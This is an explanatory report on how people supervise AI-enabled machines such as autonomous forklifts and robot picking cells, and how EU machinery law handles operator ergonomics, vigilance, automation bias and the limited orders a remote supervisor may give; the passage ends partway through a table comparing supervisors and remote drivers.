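# Human supervision of AI-enabled machinery: European design law, operator skills and the limits of oversight

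## From operating a machine to supervising one

Human supervision of AI-enabled machinery means watching over machines that run without continuous human control and stepping in when they fail or get stuck. In these machines, software, often trained on data, does some of the sensing or deciding that an operator once did. One example is a forklift that finds its own pallets.

European Union law requires manufacturers to design machines around what people can do, including how long they can concentrate. The current law, the Machinery Directive (Directive 2006/42/EC), applies until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) replaces it. Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the Directive does not deal with autonomous machines as such. It is therefore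 not obvious what the duty to respect human limits requires of a manufacturer when a person supervises the machine instead of operating it.

### One forklift, three jobs

The TWA Reach is a warehouse forklift made by Third Wave Automation. According to MHL News' *Forklift Fleet Management Solution* (2024), it has four modes: manual operation, remote operation, remote assist and fully autonomous. A person working with the truck can therefore have very different jobs, depending on the mode.

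In manual mode, a driver on the truck steers, brakes, lifts the load and watches for people on foot. The driver also hears when the motor strains and feels when the load shifts. The work is tiring, but it almost always keeps the driver busy.

Remote driving moves that person to a desk and leaves most of the task intact. The French logistics company Geodis tried it with equipment from the vendor Phantom Auto. Forkliftaction's *Remote operation grows* describes a demonstration in California where the driver sat 15 metres from the truck, with one hand on a wheel and the other on a joystick, watching six camera views on a monitor. The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST has driven a modified forklift from 260 kilometres away, so distance is not much of an obstacle. A remote driver can switch between trucks in different warehouses but drives only one at a time, an arrangement Phantom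 Auto's co-founder calls "one-to-one" in Inside Logistics' *Remote control forklifts*. That article dates from the Covid-19 period and rests mostly on the vendor's own account. The remote driver loses direct contact with the machine. The logistics company DHL lists the absence of physical sensing among the challenges of remote operation because it makes informed decisions harder.

Supervision is a bigger change. In fully autonomous mode the truck steers, brakes and lifts by itself, and one person at a desk looks after several trucks. ADAPT, a research forklift for construction sites, shows in some detail what people still do. Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues (2025) started from a commercial forklift that was already remote-controlled and had no seat. They added cameras, laser scanners and a neural network that recognises pallets, and used conventional software for planning and control. A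 person first guides the machine around the site so that it can build a map, then marks the loading and unloading areas and specifies which pallets go where, and how many. The forklift then finds the pallets, plans its path and stops before obstacles, while people on site can follow its state on a tablet. Huemer and colleagues acknowledge that complete reliability is not yet achievable on a construction site, so they designed the forklift to let workers intervene for operational or safety reasons and to resume work afterwards.

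How often someone has to intervene varies with the machine and the site. Robotics 24/7's *Autonomous Lift Trucks* describes a Crown tow tractor that mostly runs by itself, though a trained operator might drive it up to 10% of the time for reasons such as an unexpected obstacle, an unscheduled delivery or a trip to the charging station. People typically operate a reach truck from the same range only to take it to charging or maintenance, or to recover it after a fault or other exception has stopped it.

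| | Driver on the truck | Remote driver | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks per person | One | One at a time | Often several |
| Steering, braking, lifting | The person | The person | The machine |
| Noticing people and obstacles | By eye, ear and feel | Through cameras and microphones | The machine's sensors; the person sees alerts and camera views |
| When the truck cannot go on | The driver is already there and knows what led up to it | The driver has been watching and knows most of what led up to it | The supervisor has to work out what happened, then advise, take over or send someone |
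| When all goes well | Driving | Driving | Watching, or other work until an alert comes |

So the person no longer does the continuous tasks, but instead monitors the machines, diagnoses what has gone wrong, intervenes, and recovers machines that have stopped. The last three tasks come up only when something is out of the ordinary. A supervisor may have to go from near-idleness to a difficult judgement about a truck that nobody has looked at for an hour.

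Researchers on driverless road vehicles have drawn finer distinctions, most of which also apply to forklifts. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, review a field in which the same word often names different tasks. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes in real time. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself while the person supplies information or permission, for instance by identifying an object the software cannot classify. Remote intervention means overriding the vehicle without steering it, for example by ordering a safe stop or releasing it to continue. Remote monitoring means observing and assessing the data the vehicle sends. Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as a precondition of driving and assistance rather than as a separate form of operation. This is reasonable for their purpose, but monitoring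 may fill most of a supervisor's shift. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) adds communication, emergency handling and fleet management to the list of control-room tasks.

*Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of robot operators, divides monitoring into watching camera feeds continuously and "manage-by-exception", in which operators respond to alerts. Many jobs probably mix the two.

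### Two meanings of "AI-supervised machine"

The phrase "AI-supervised machine" can mean two things. In one arrangement, AI controls the machine and a person supervises it, as with the autonomous forklift. In the other, AI monitors a machine or an industrial process and reports faults or recommends a response, while a person supervises the AI. For example, when software suggests why a pressure is rising, the control-room operator still runs the plant but must also judge the software's advice.

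This report covers both arrangements because in each, a person relies on software for some of their information and remains responsible for catching its mistakes. Some of the evidence on how well people do this comes from automation without machine learning. It is still relevant because the human task is similar. Someone watches a system that usually works and has to notice when it doesn't. This evidence is less informative about faults specific to machine learning, such as a detector missing an object for no reason a person would anticipate.

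### Four limits of the person at the desk

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor who opens the camera view of a stopped forklift may see a pallet in front of it and still not know whether the pallet is its load or an obstruction. Supervisors also need to know how the machine works. ADAPT actively detects obstacles when travelling forward, but Huemer and colleagues did not consider obstacle detection beyond terrain mapping essential when the forklift backs up to a pallet. A supervisor who did not know this could badly misjudge the risk to someone standing behind the forklift.

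People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Someone monitoring six camera views through a quiet night shift is more likely to miss a strap trailing from a load late in the shift than at the start. OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, advises designers to avoid requiring sustained attention where possible, or at least to provide technical support.

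Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, without adequate checking. If the screen shows a clear path, a supervisor may release a waiting truck without opening the camera view. If no alert appears, the supervisor may assume that all the trucks are running normally even though one has a dirty sensor.

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill through lack of use. A former forklift driver who now takes the controls once a month, to back a truck with a raised load out of a narrow aisle, gets little practice, all of it at difficult manoeuvres. Some remote operators may never have had the skill, since, according to Inside Logistics, Phantom Auto did not require its drivers to have previous forklift experience.

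A remedy for one of these limits can make another worse. Alerts mean the supervisor does not have to watch camera feeds for long periods, but they make it easier to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert, and they leave the supervisor knowing less about what led up to each problem. Asking the supervisor to drive a truck by hand every day would preserve skill but take attention away from the other trucks.

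### How EU machinery law works

EU machinery law regulates the design and sale of forklifts. Its core is a list of essential health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before it is sold in the EU, set out in Annex I of the Directive and Annex III of the Regulation. Most of them set an objective without prescribing how to meet it. For example, a fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, but the manufacturer chooses how to prevent this. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the design must come as close to it as possible.

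The manufacturer's risk assessment determines which requirements apply to a given machine. For an autonomous forklift, the manufacturer would begin by defining the machine's limits, including the loads, floors and aisles it is for and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use in a way not intended in the instructions but that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. The manufacturer would then identify hazards, such as striking a pedestrian, estimate how severe and how probable the injury is, and decide whether the risk needs reducing. Under the Regulation, the assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from self-evolving behaviour, the legal term for behaviour or logic that changes through learning. Arguably, a supervisor who stops checking the cameras because the alerts have always been right is showing readily predictable human behaviour, in which case the manufacturer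 has to plan for it.

Manufacturers must reduce risks in a fixed order. They first eliminate the hazard or minimise the risk through the design itself, for example by building a truck too slow to do much harm. They then add protective measures against the remaining risks, such as a scanner that stops the truck when it detects a person. Stopping the truck is a safety function, meaning that its failure could increase the risk of injury. Finally, manufacturers tell users what risks are left and whether they need particular training. Although a stop button on the supervisor's desk is equipment, it protects the pedestrian only if the supervisor notices the danger in time, and the Regulation allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards.

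Harmonised standards supply most of the technical detail. The EU cites these standards in its Official Journal, and a machine that complies with one is presumed to meet the essential requirements that the standard covers. One of them, EN 614-1 on ergonomic design, calls for designers to analyse operators' tasks, according to OSHwiki. The system works less well where no suitable standard exists. Adler and Klaes found in 2022 that the standards for safety-related software were written for conventional programming, so a manufacturer could hardly show compliance when machine learning performed a safety-relevant function. The most demanding level in those standards allows a safety function to fail in between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 demands. By their estimate, learned models for common classification tasks erred between once in ten cases and once in a thousand. They proposed that manufacturers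 instead submit an assurance case, a structured argument that sets out its evidence and assumptions for an auditor to examine.

In a conformity assessment, a manufacturer demonstrates that a machine meets the requirements. For most machines, the manufacturer does this alone, then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, which allows sale throughout the EU. The Regulation is stricter about some categories. Manufacturers of devices that detect people may assess them alone only if they have followed harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission, that cover all the relevant requirements. If a safety component has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, an independent organisation known as a notified body must take part in the assessment. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that further rules, on high-risk AI, are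 due to enter machinery law by August 2028.

According to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, all these duties fall on manufacturers and others in the supply chain, such as importers. They do not fall on the employer who puts the machine to work. Member States may set their own rules to protect workers who use machinery, as long as those rules do not allow changes to the machine that conflict with the Regulation. Adler and Klaes make the same distinction, saying that the manufacturer must show that the machine is acceptably safe for its intended use, while the operating company must show that it is acceptably safe in the way the company actually uses it.

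This division is awkward for supervision. The manufacturer designs the screen, the alerts and what the machine does when nobody responds to them, and writes the instructions, including any on training. The employer decides how many trucks one person watches, for how long, with what other work, and whether that person still drives. An employer who assigns eight trucks to a supervisor whose desk was designed for three changes the job a great deal without altering any machine.

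One company can also hold both roles. A firm that builds machinery for its own use counts as its manufacturer, and so does a business that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine. This means a change that the original manufacturer did not foresee, which creates a new hazard or increases a risk and calls for certain new protective measures. A warehouse company that fits its old forklifts with self-driving equipment could fall under that rule, and would then have to assess the risks and declare the conformity of the modified trucks itself.

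## The legal duty to design machines around human limits

In both laws, the manufacturer's duty to respect human limits is mainly in a short section, 1.1.6, titled "Ergonomics". The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) has it in Annex I, and the Regulation has a longer version in Annex III. Neither version mentions supervisors, although sections 3.1.1 and 3.2.4 of the Regulation's annex deal with the supervisors of autonomous mobile machines. But both versions include the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which describes much of a supervisor's shift.

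### Section 1.1.6, old and new

| | Directive | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall duty | Reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue, and physical and psychological stress to the minimum possible | Eliminate them or reduce them to the minimum possible |
| Status of the principles | Examples ("such as") | A minimum list ("at least") |
| Body size, strength and stamina | Allow for differences between operators | The same |
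| Posture and force | Not listed | Avoid demanding postures and movements, and force beyond the operator's capacity |
| Space | Leave enough room to move | The same |
| Work rate | Avoid a rate that the machine determines | The same |
| Monitoring | Avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration | The same |
| Interface | Fit it to the operators a manufacturer can foresee | The same, expressly including self-evolving machines |
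| Response and communication | Not listed | Where relevant, self-evolving machines must respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are about to do |

The Directive introduces the principles with "such as", which makes them examples, so a manufacturer could arguably skip one and point to its work on the others. The Regulation changes the wording to "at least", so manufacturers must consider all seven. The section still does not ban long monitoring, because it requires manufacturers to reduce fatigue and stress "taking into account" the principles. But a manufacturer whose machine needs monitoring must be able to show that it considered this demand and reduced the resulting fatigue and stress as far as it could.

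The wording limits the duty in two other ways. The duty applies only "under the intended conditions of use", which the manufacturer defines. If the instructions specify one supervisor for three trucks and a warehouse gives one supervisor eight, section 1.1.6 probably does not cover the extra strain, although other clauses require the manufacturer to consider foreseeable misuse. The section also protects only the operator. Protection for a pedestrian whom a tired operator fails to see has to come from other parts of the annex.

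The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the essential health and safety requirements* (2015) is the most detailed official explanation of the older principles. It is a set of sheets, mostly from 2010 and 2011, that supplement the Commission's general guide to the Directive. KANBrief's *Ergonomics in the Guide to application of the Machinery Directive* (2012) explains that the general guide is meant mainly for designers, prevention experts and market surveillance staff, and that engineers should not treat ergonomics as optional.

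The Commission's view of work rate covers both pieces per hour and mental work rate, meaning the number and complexity of the mental operations a person has to perform. It quotes the standard EN 1005-3, under which individuals should have full control of their work rate and be able to start and stop the machine at any moment. An operator who has to respond to a screen every few seconds can therefore face the same problem as one working at a conveyor belt.

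The Commission says a decline in vigilance first becomes evident after about 30 minutes of monitoring. It advises designers to vary the operator's tasks, make signals stronger, use alarms that reach more than one sense and tell operators how well they are doing. People react more slowly to rare signals, but frequent unimportant signals make the important ones harder to pick out.

The sheet on interfaces bears most directly on supervised machines. One of the Commission's examples of bad design is a highly automated system with "left over tasks", where the operator is present only to do what the machine cannot. Many supervision jobs come about because the manufacturer automates what it can and gives a person the rest.

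The Regulation's new principle on posture and force applies to all machines. Its other two additions concern machines "with intended fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The first requires their interfaces to suit the foreseeable operators, which was already required of all machines. The second requires them, where relevant, to respond to people in words, gestures or movements and to tell operators what they are going to do and why. An autonomous forklift might project its intended path onto the floor, and its screen might show that it has stopped because it cannot tell a pallet from a shadow. Knowing the reason for a stop helps a supervisor maintain situation awareness because there is less to work out.

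Which machines this covers is in dispute. According to the minutes in the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, argued that "self-evolving" covers only software that continues to learn after the machine goes into service. The Commission replied that it depends on whether the machine's action or reaction is predictable. CEMA's reading would exclude a vision system that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes, and most current systems may be of that kind. While discussing which products need third-party assessment, the Commission also said that AI without a safety function is outside the Regulation's scope. That is hard to reconcile with section 1.1.6, which does not limit the new principles to safety functions.

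### The clauses around it

Section 1.1.2(b) sets the order of protective measures, with safe design first and information and training last. It applies to every machine, whereas section 1.1.6 applies only where the corresponding hazard exists. The Regulation also makes the first step slightly stricter than it was under the Directive, which required manufacturers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible". Manufacturers must now eliminate the hazard, and may minimise the risk instead only if elimination is not possible.

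Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to be designed so that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. The Directive already contained this requirement, and it may be the most valuable clause for people near a supervised machine. The Commission's own guidance lists monotony and reduced vigilance as key contributors to human error, so a manufacturer that designs a job consisting of hours of watching can hardly claim that a missed signal was unforeseeable. It must then make sure that the miss does no harm, for instance by having the truck stop by itself. However, in *Machine head*, Murphy (2026), an in-house lawyer at the automation company Pilz, expects manufacturers to struggle to foresee every interaction and misuse where AI is involved.

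Under section 1.6.4, manufacturers must limit the need for operators to intervene and make any unavoidable intervention easy and safe. The wording is general and would naturally cover a person who has to help a machine during its normal work. A manufacturer might argue that the clause concerns only jobs such as clearing a blockage, because it appears in the chapter on maintenance.

Section 1.7.1.1 requires that the information an operator needs to control the machine be unambiguous, easy to understand and not so plentiful that it overloads the operator. A separate clause requires a warning sound or light where a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people.

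These requirements can conflict. When a machine needs fewer interventions, its operator spends longer watching with nothing to do, which the monitoring principle is supposed to prevent. The best solution is probably to design the machine so that nobody has to watch it. If it reliably detects its own difficulties, stops safely and calls someone, that person can do other work in the meantime. Without reliable detection, reducing the number of interventions may make the remaining ones more dangerous.

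### Can a watchful person replace a safer design?

Together, the clauses support the argument that a manufacturer may not rely on human supervision to make up for a hazard it could have designed out.

Suppose a manufacturer leaves the rear scanner off an autonomous forklift to save money and instructs the supervisor to check the rear camera whenever the truck reverses. The manufacturer has skipped a step, because a scanner that stops the truck is a protective measure, suitable scanners are on sale, and instructions come last in the order of measures. The supervisor's attention is covered only by those instructions. It is not part of the truck's design, nor is it a guard or a protective device, which the Regulation defines as a device that reduces risk. A missed check is also a foreseeable error that leads directly to a hazardous situation.

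The main objection is that the law itself sometimes relies on people watching. Section 1.2.2 requires either that operators can make sure from their position that nobody is in the danger zone before a machine starts, or that the control system prevents a start while someone is there. The clause does not rank the automatic option higher. The Regulation also accepts devices that work only through the operator, such as two-hand controls and controls that keep a machine running only while someone holds them.

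I think these examples narrow the argument without defeating it.

 

Looking before starting a machine takes a few seconds, and the operator is about to act anyway. If the machine has a control that the operator must hold, it stops when the operator lets go, faints or walks away. But when a supervisor is watching a truck through a camera, the truck keeps moving unless the supervisor intervenes. The emergency stop, which the law allows only as a backup, also depends on someone acting.

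Another objection is that the order of measures includes information and training, so manufacturers may leave the remaining risks to informed users once design and protective measures can do no more. This narrows the argument. A manufacturer may rely on a person's attention only for risks that remain after it has done what is possible by other means, and most disputes will be about what was possible. The manufacturer must also design the monitoring task so that people can do it.

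### The state of the art and the "minimum possible"

General Principle 3 in both annexes is the state-of-the-art clause, which requires a machine only to come as close as it can to an unattainable objective. A dispute about overhead power lines at the same April 2025 expert group meeting suggests how manufacturers might use it. Industry federations argued that some mobile machines had no ready technical means of avoiding contact with the lines. Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, wanted only solutions already on the market to count. The trade union institute ETUI replied that solutions existed for certain farm machines, which had been involved in many fatal accidents. Germany objected to the group endorsing any particular state of the art because technology would advance, and the European Commission agreed.

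A maker of supervised machines would similarly have only a partial defence if it argued that somebody has to keep watch because no vision system recognises every object. Even if that is true, the manufacturer would still have to reduce long periods of monitoring as far as possible, and the standard rises as the technology improves. A level of human help that was unavoidable in 2022 may be hard to justify in a machine that goes on sale in 2027.

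"Minimum possible" is harder to define. The Regulation requires manufacturers to state the noise level at the workstation once it exceeds 70 decibels. It sets no such figure for mental stress, although one part of the EN ISO 10075 series covers ways of measuring mental workload. The minimum may also be the wrong target. The European Commission's guidance follows that series in using "mental stress" for everything that acts on the operator's mind, including the ordinary demands of the work. It therefore tells designers to aim for an optimal level of stress rather than the lowest achievable one, because having too little to do leads to monotony and reduced vigilance. This is sensible, but it departs from the wording of the law, which now requires stress to be "eliminated or reduced to the minimum possible". The guidance and the law are consistent only if "stress" in the law means harmful strain.

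Enforcement is likely to be weak. Most manufacturers assess their own machines, so no outsider checks their ergonomics before sale. National market surveillance authorities are responsible for checks after sale, but the Commission considers them under-resourced (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). As of 2025, their joint campaigns dealt with scissor lifts, circular saws, chainsaws and handheld lasers. An inspector can measure the gap in a saw guard in a minute, but would need to observe several shifts to judge whether a monitoring job is too long.

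Accident statistics may not help much either. A study for the Commission has encountered inconsistent national data with little detail, and industry representatives want investigators to establish whether the machine was at fault. When a supervisor misses a signal, it is easy to record the cause as human error and leave out the design that made the error likely.

Even physical ergonomics has proved difficult to standardise. Germany objected to a standard for household appliances because it feared that hands could reach moving parts. In 2025 the Commission put the objection on hold, partly for lack of up-to-date measurements of hands and fingers. Attention varies more than finger size does, both between people and within a single shift.

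### A robot cell that asks for help

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm behind a fence takes mixed metal parts from a bin and packs them into boxes. A neural network uses camera images to select where to grip each part. When the network's confidence is low, the system sends a picture to a person at a screen, who confirms the proposed grip or marks a better one. The company that combines the arm, gripper, camera and fence into a working cell is the manufacturer of that cell.

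Suppose the robot attempts 600 picks an hour and is unsure about 5% of them. The person gets 30 requests an hour, or one every two minutes. If each takes four seconds, the person works for two minutes an hour and waits for 58. If the manufacturer makes the software more cautious, so that it requests help with 40% of picks, a request arrives every 15 seconds. Both settings give the person a left-over task. The first comes close to the monitoring that section 1.1.6 tells manufacturers to avoid, and the second to a machine-determined work rate.

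First, the order of measures means that the manufacturer may not rely on the person at the screen to prevent a bad grip from dropping or throwing a heavy part. The fence has to contain the part, or the robot has to move slowly enough that the part stays in the gripper. If workers refill the bin by hand, an interlocked gate or a light curtain has to stop the robot before anyone can reach it. Relying on the person at the screen to notice a hand in the picture would not be enough. With these measures in place, a wrong confirmation, which is a foreseeable error, at worst damages a part.

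Limiting interventions under section 1.6.4 means reducing the number of requests the robot makes. Better lighting over the bin, a second camera, or more training on the parts that cause trouble might achieve this. The robot could also put doubtful parts in a separate tray for someone to sort by hand once an hour. This may well be the best design, because it would replace a shift of waiting with a short, ordinary task.

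If some requests have to remain, the manufacturer can decide how they arrive. The robot can carry on with other parts while requests collect in a queue, so that the person can answer them in batches at their own pace. A sound and a light can signal that the queue is filling, so the person does not have to watch the screen. A countdown that forces an answer within five seconds would be difficult to defend. The employer decides whether the person has other work between batches, but the manufacturer can make that possible and say in the instructions that the job is designed for it.

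The screen should show the part, the proposed grip and the reason for the doubt, and leave out the dozens of other grips the software considered. This would satisfy section 1.7.1.1 and, if the cell counts as self-evolving, the new duty to communicate planned actions. If the network is frozen, whether the cell counts depends on whether CEMA's or the Commission's reading is correct. If the network retrains itself every night on the day's confirmations, the cell is self-evolving on either reading, and a tired person who confirms bad grips in the afternoon is also training the robot to repeat them. Section 1.2.1 then requires the manufacturer to prevent any learned change that could lead to a hazardous situation.

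A manufacturer could cite the state of the art in its defence, since no vision system grips every part correctly. That explains the requests, but it does not excuse a countdown or an eight-hour watch. Still, nobody may well ever raise the matter, because the manufacturer can normally declare conformity alone. The vision system chooses grips and performs no safety function, so it does not bring the cell into the category that needs a notified body.

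### Standards in late 2026

Several standards can help manufacturers design machines around human limits. EN ISO 12100 sets out the general method for assessing and reducing risk. EN 614-1 covers ergonomic design in general, and EN 614-2 deals with how a machine's design shapes the operator's tasks, including how functions are divided between person and machine. The EN ISO 10075 series addresses mental workload, and its second part gives detailed advice on avoiding monotony and reduced vigilance. For robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots in one part and robot applications and cells in the other.

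Harmonised standards provide the least coverage for vigilance, where supervision needs it most. In a table from July 2010, the European Commission matched each ergonomic factor with the harmonised standards from the responsible European committee. Under "concentration", it listed standards for mental operations and cognitive performance but left the entry for vigilance empty. The EN ISO 10075 series does not appear in the table. A manufacturer could follow the series as good practice, but the table listed no standard that would give a presumption of conformity on vigilance.

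*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015*, published on 7 September 2026, cites the 2025 edition of the robot standard, EN ISO 10218, under the Directive, so compliance with the standard now creates a presumption of conformity. The decision also repeals the Directive's entire list of standards from 20 January 2027. A manufacturer that places a robot cell on the market on or after that date can rely on the presumption only if the European Commission has already cited the standard under the Regulation.

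In April 2026 the first list under the Regulation had not yet appeared, and the European Commission called it a priority. Reviewers had nearly finished comparing about 670 existing standards with the new requirements. The Commission plans to carry many of them over, with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. FEES, the federation of European ergonomics societies, had earlier estimated in *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery* that the changed requirements would affect about 60% of the standards.

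In January 2025 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for new standards on self-evolving machinery, robotics, and ergonomics, including cognitive workload and psychological stress. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) also call for provisions on the skills operators need to use machines safely. The deadline for the most urgent standards was 20 January 2026, and the rest are due by 2034. Three months after the request, the standards bodies' representative did not know of any machinery committee working specifically on AI.

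Two other problems have slowed work on the standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have access to certain harmonised standards, and the copyright questions that followed delayed the citation of standards shared with the international body ISO. That problem has eased, since the September 2026 decision cites more than 30 of them. The second problem is that France has argued that the draft revision of ISO 12100 conflicts with the Regulation, because it would allow alternatives to physical guards where guards are impractical. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed reforms in October 2026 to speed up standard-setting. These reforms are very unlikely to take effect before January.

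The Commission's guide to the Regulation, which has a working group on AI, was also still in draft in April 2026 and will not be binding. Where the standards have a gap, a notified body is at least involved for devices that detect people, but not for an ordinary robot cell. The manufacturer of a robot cell therefore has to decide for itself how much monitoring is too much for an operator.

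## What the law lets a remote supervisor do

The law is more specific about the person supervising an autonomous mobile machine, such as the autonomous forklift, than about the person supervising a fixed robot cell. For mobile machines, chapter 3 of Annex III to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defines a supervisor, lists the few orders a supervisor may give remotely, and requires the machine to perform its safety functions without the supervisor's help.

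### Drivers and supervisors

Section 3.1.1 defines a driver as an operator responsible for a machine's movement, who may ride on it, walk beside it or guide it by remote control. A supervisor is responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, which has a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions, within its travel and working area, "without permanent interaction of an operator". The section describes the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that delivers information or alerts and accepts limited orders.

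The ergonomics clause protects operators, and it probably covers supervisors too. Anyone who operates or moves a machine is an operator in machinery law, and a supervisor who restarts a truck or sends it to a parking bay does both. A manufacturer might argue that the clause excludes supervisors because these definitions call the driver an "operator" and the supervisor only a "person", but that argument is weak given the broader meaning of "operator" in machinery law.

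### Stop, start, move to safety

Under section 3.2.4, the supervisory function must give the supervisor enough information for "a complete and accurate view" of how the machine is operating, where it is moving and whether its position is safe. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention, including ones about to happen.

This relies heavily on the alerts, which cover only the problems that the machine can detect. A truck can send an alert when its path is blocked or a motor has overheated, but not when its detector misses an object altogether.

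The function may allow only three orders: stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. If an autonomous forklift stops in front of plastic wrap hanging from a rack, the supervisor can order a restart, but the truck will stay where it is as long as its scanner treats the wrap as an obstacle. The supervisor can also send the truck to a parking bay. The function must not let the supervisor tell the truck to ignore the wrap or draw a new path around it. Much of what researchers on road vehicles call remote assistance is therefore allowed only if it ends in one of the three orders. Assigning ordinary work, such as the next pallet to fetch, presumably goes through separate fleet software, although this is not stated in the section.

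The function must accept these orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through something like a camera, and the protective devices are working. This is sensible for starting and moving, but the wording also covers stopping. Read literally, it would prevent a supervisor whose camera picture freezes from stopping a moving truck, which legislators are unlikely to have intended. A manufacturer can avoid most of the problem by making the truck stop automatically when the picture is lost.

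The condition about protective devices also means that if a truck's scanner fails in the middle of a busy aisle, the supervisor may not send the truck to a parking bay. Someone has to fetch it or drive it out by remote control.

Finally, the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active. This must refer to the autonomous mode, since otherwise a lost connection would also stop a truck with a driver on board.

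### Safety functions that do not depend on the supervisor

Section 3.3 requires the control system of an autonomous mobile machine to perform the safety functions by itself, even when the machine is carrying out a supervisor's order. If a supervisor restarts a truck without noticing a person behind it, the truck's control system must still protect that person.

Section 3.3.3 gives two ways to do this, and the risk assessment determines whether the manufacturer needs one or both. The first is to enclose the area where the machine works with guards or protective devices. The second is to fit the machine with devices that detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. A warehouse that closes an aisle to pedestrians could use the first method, but one where people and trucks share the aisles needs the second.

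The supervisor is kept out of this largely because a remote response takes too long. A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in the ten seconds a supervisor might need to notice an alert, open the camera view and press stop. The supervisor's stop order is useful for slower problems, such as a load that has begun to lean or a leak on the floor.

A supervisor who oversees several trucks from one desk could restart truck 5 while looking at the camera on truck 6. Section 3.3 should make this mistake harder, because it requires each remote control unit to identify clearly which machine it controls and to affect only that machine.

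German accident insurers give the remote supervisor slightly more to do. *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026), guidance from their umbrella organisation, DGUV, covers restricted sites where authorised people and automated vehicles mix. For all but the simplest vehicles, which follow a fixed lane, it calls for central monitoring with the option of shutting vehicles down. Vehicles must also detect their own failures and go into a safe state, but the guidance accepts that people may need to intervene, directly or remotely, where technical protection falls short. The guidance refers to the Directive. Under the Regulation, a manufacturer could not use that allowance for intervention to leave a safety function to the supervisor.

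### Permanent link, occasional attention?

The definition of the supervisory function seems to conflict with the rules for it. Under the definition, surveillance is "non permanent", but the rules require the function to be active whenever the machine runs autonomously and to provide a complete and accurate view. These statements can be reconciled in at least four ways, which would give the supervisor very different jobs.

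On one reading, the machine has to stay connected and make the information available continuously, but the supervisor can look at it only after an alert or during an occasional check. This fits the wording well. The information only has to "enable" a complete view, and alerts would have little purpose if somebody were always watching. The supervisor can do other work in between, so the screen should show what happened before the alert as well as what is happening now.

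A stricter interpretation emphasizes "complete and accurate" and requires the supervisor to watch continuously. This leaves "non permanent" with almost no meaning. It also requires the prolonged concentration that manufacturers are supposed to avoid under section 1.1.6, and would make it practically impossible for one person to supervise eight trucks. An employer might still adopt it out of caution, particularly after an accident.

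The function could also count as active only while a supervisor is on duty, since nobody is supervising a truck that sends alerts to an empty room, even if the connection works. On this interpretation, the supervisor does not have to watch but has to be present and free to respond. The machine needs a way to detect this, such as a login or an occasional request for confirmation. Requests that come too often become another task whose pace the machine sets, but if they are rare, the truck might run for an hour after the supervisor has gone home.

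"Non permanent" may instead mean only that the surveillance applies in the autonomous mode and ends when a driver takes over. Section 3.2.4 does call the function "specific to the autonomous mode". But this interpretation would still leave open how closely the supervisor has to watch while that mode is on.

The most plausible combination is a permanent connection, an on-duty supervisor and occasional attention, but the section gives no figures for how long a connection may drop before the function counts as inactive, how quickly a supervisor must respond, or how many machines one person may supervise. It refers to the view of "the machinery" in the singular, and a supervisor with eight trucks can have a complete view of at most one at a time. Section 3.6.3.3, on instructions for autonomous machines, requires the manufacturer to describe the travel areas, working areas and danger zones, but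 does not mention staffing.

The requirement for a supervisory function also applies only "where relevant". A manufacturer might decide that a small cart in a locked, fenced area needs no remote supervision, and then there would be no function to keep active. The section does not define when supervision is relevant, so the manufacturer has to justify its choice in the risk assessment.

Official guidance could settle some of this, but it has been slow to appear. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) placed guidance on autonomous mobile machinery after guidance on overhead power lines in the order of work. The chapter on power lines and three others came out in the autumn, but according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors were still finalising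 the notes on autonomous mobile machines on 11 November, ten weeks before the Regulation applies.

The guide will not be binding. The European Commission's April 2026 minutes record a discussion of an ambiguity about seat belts, in which member states warned that courts would follow the legal text even if the guide differed. Courts would do the same with the wording "non permanent".

### When the supervisor takes the wheel

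The forklift in front of the plastic wrap may have a remote driving mode, as the TWA Reach does. A supervisor who switches to it and steers around the wrap becomes responsible for the truck's movement and guides it by remote control, and so meets the definition of a driver. Other requirements then apply to the machine, even if the supervisor is using the same desk and screen.

| | Supervisor | Remote driver |
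|---|---|---|
| Responsible for | Supervising the autonomous machine | The machine's movement |
| Controls | Stop, start, move to a safe position and state | In general, everything needed to operate the machine |
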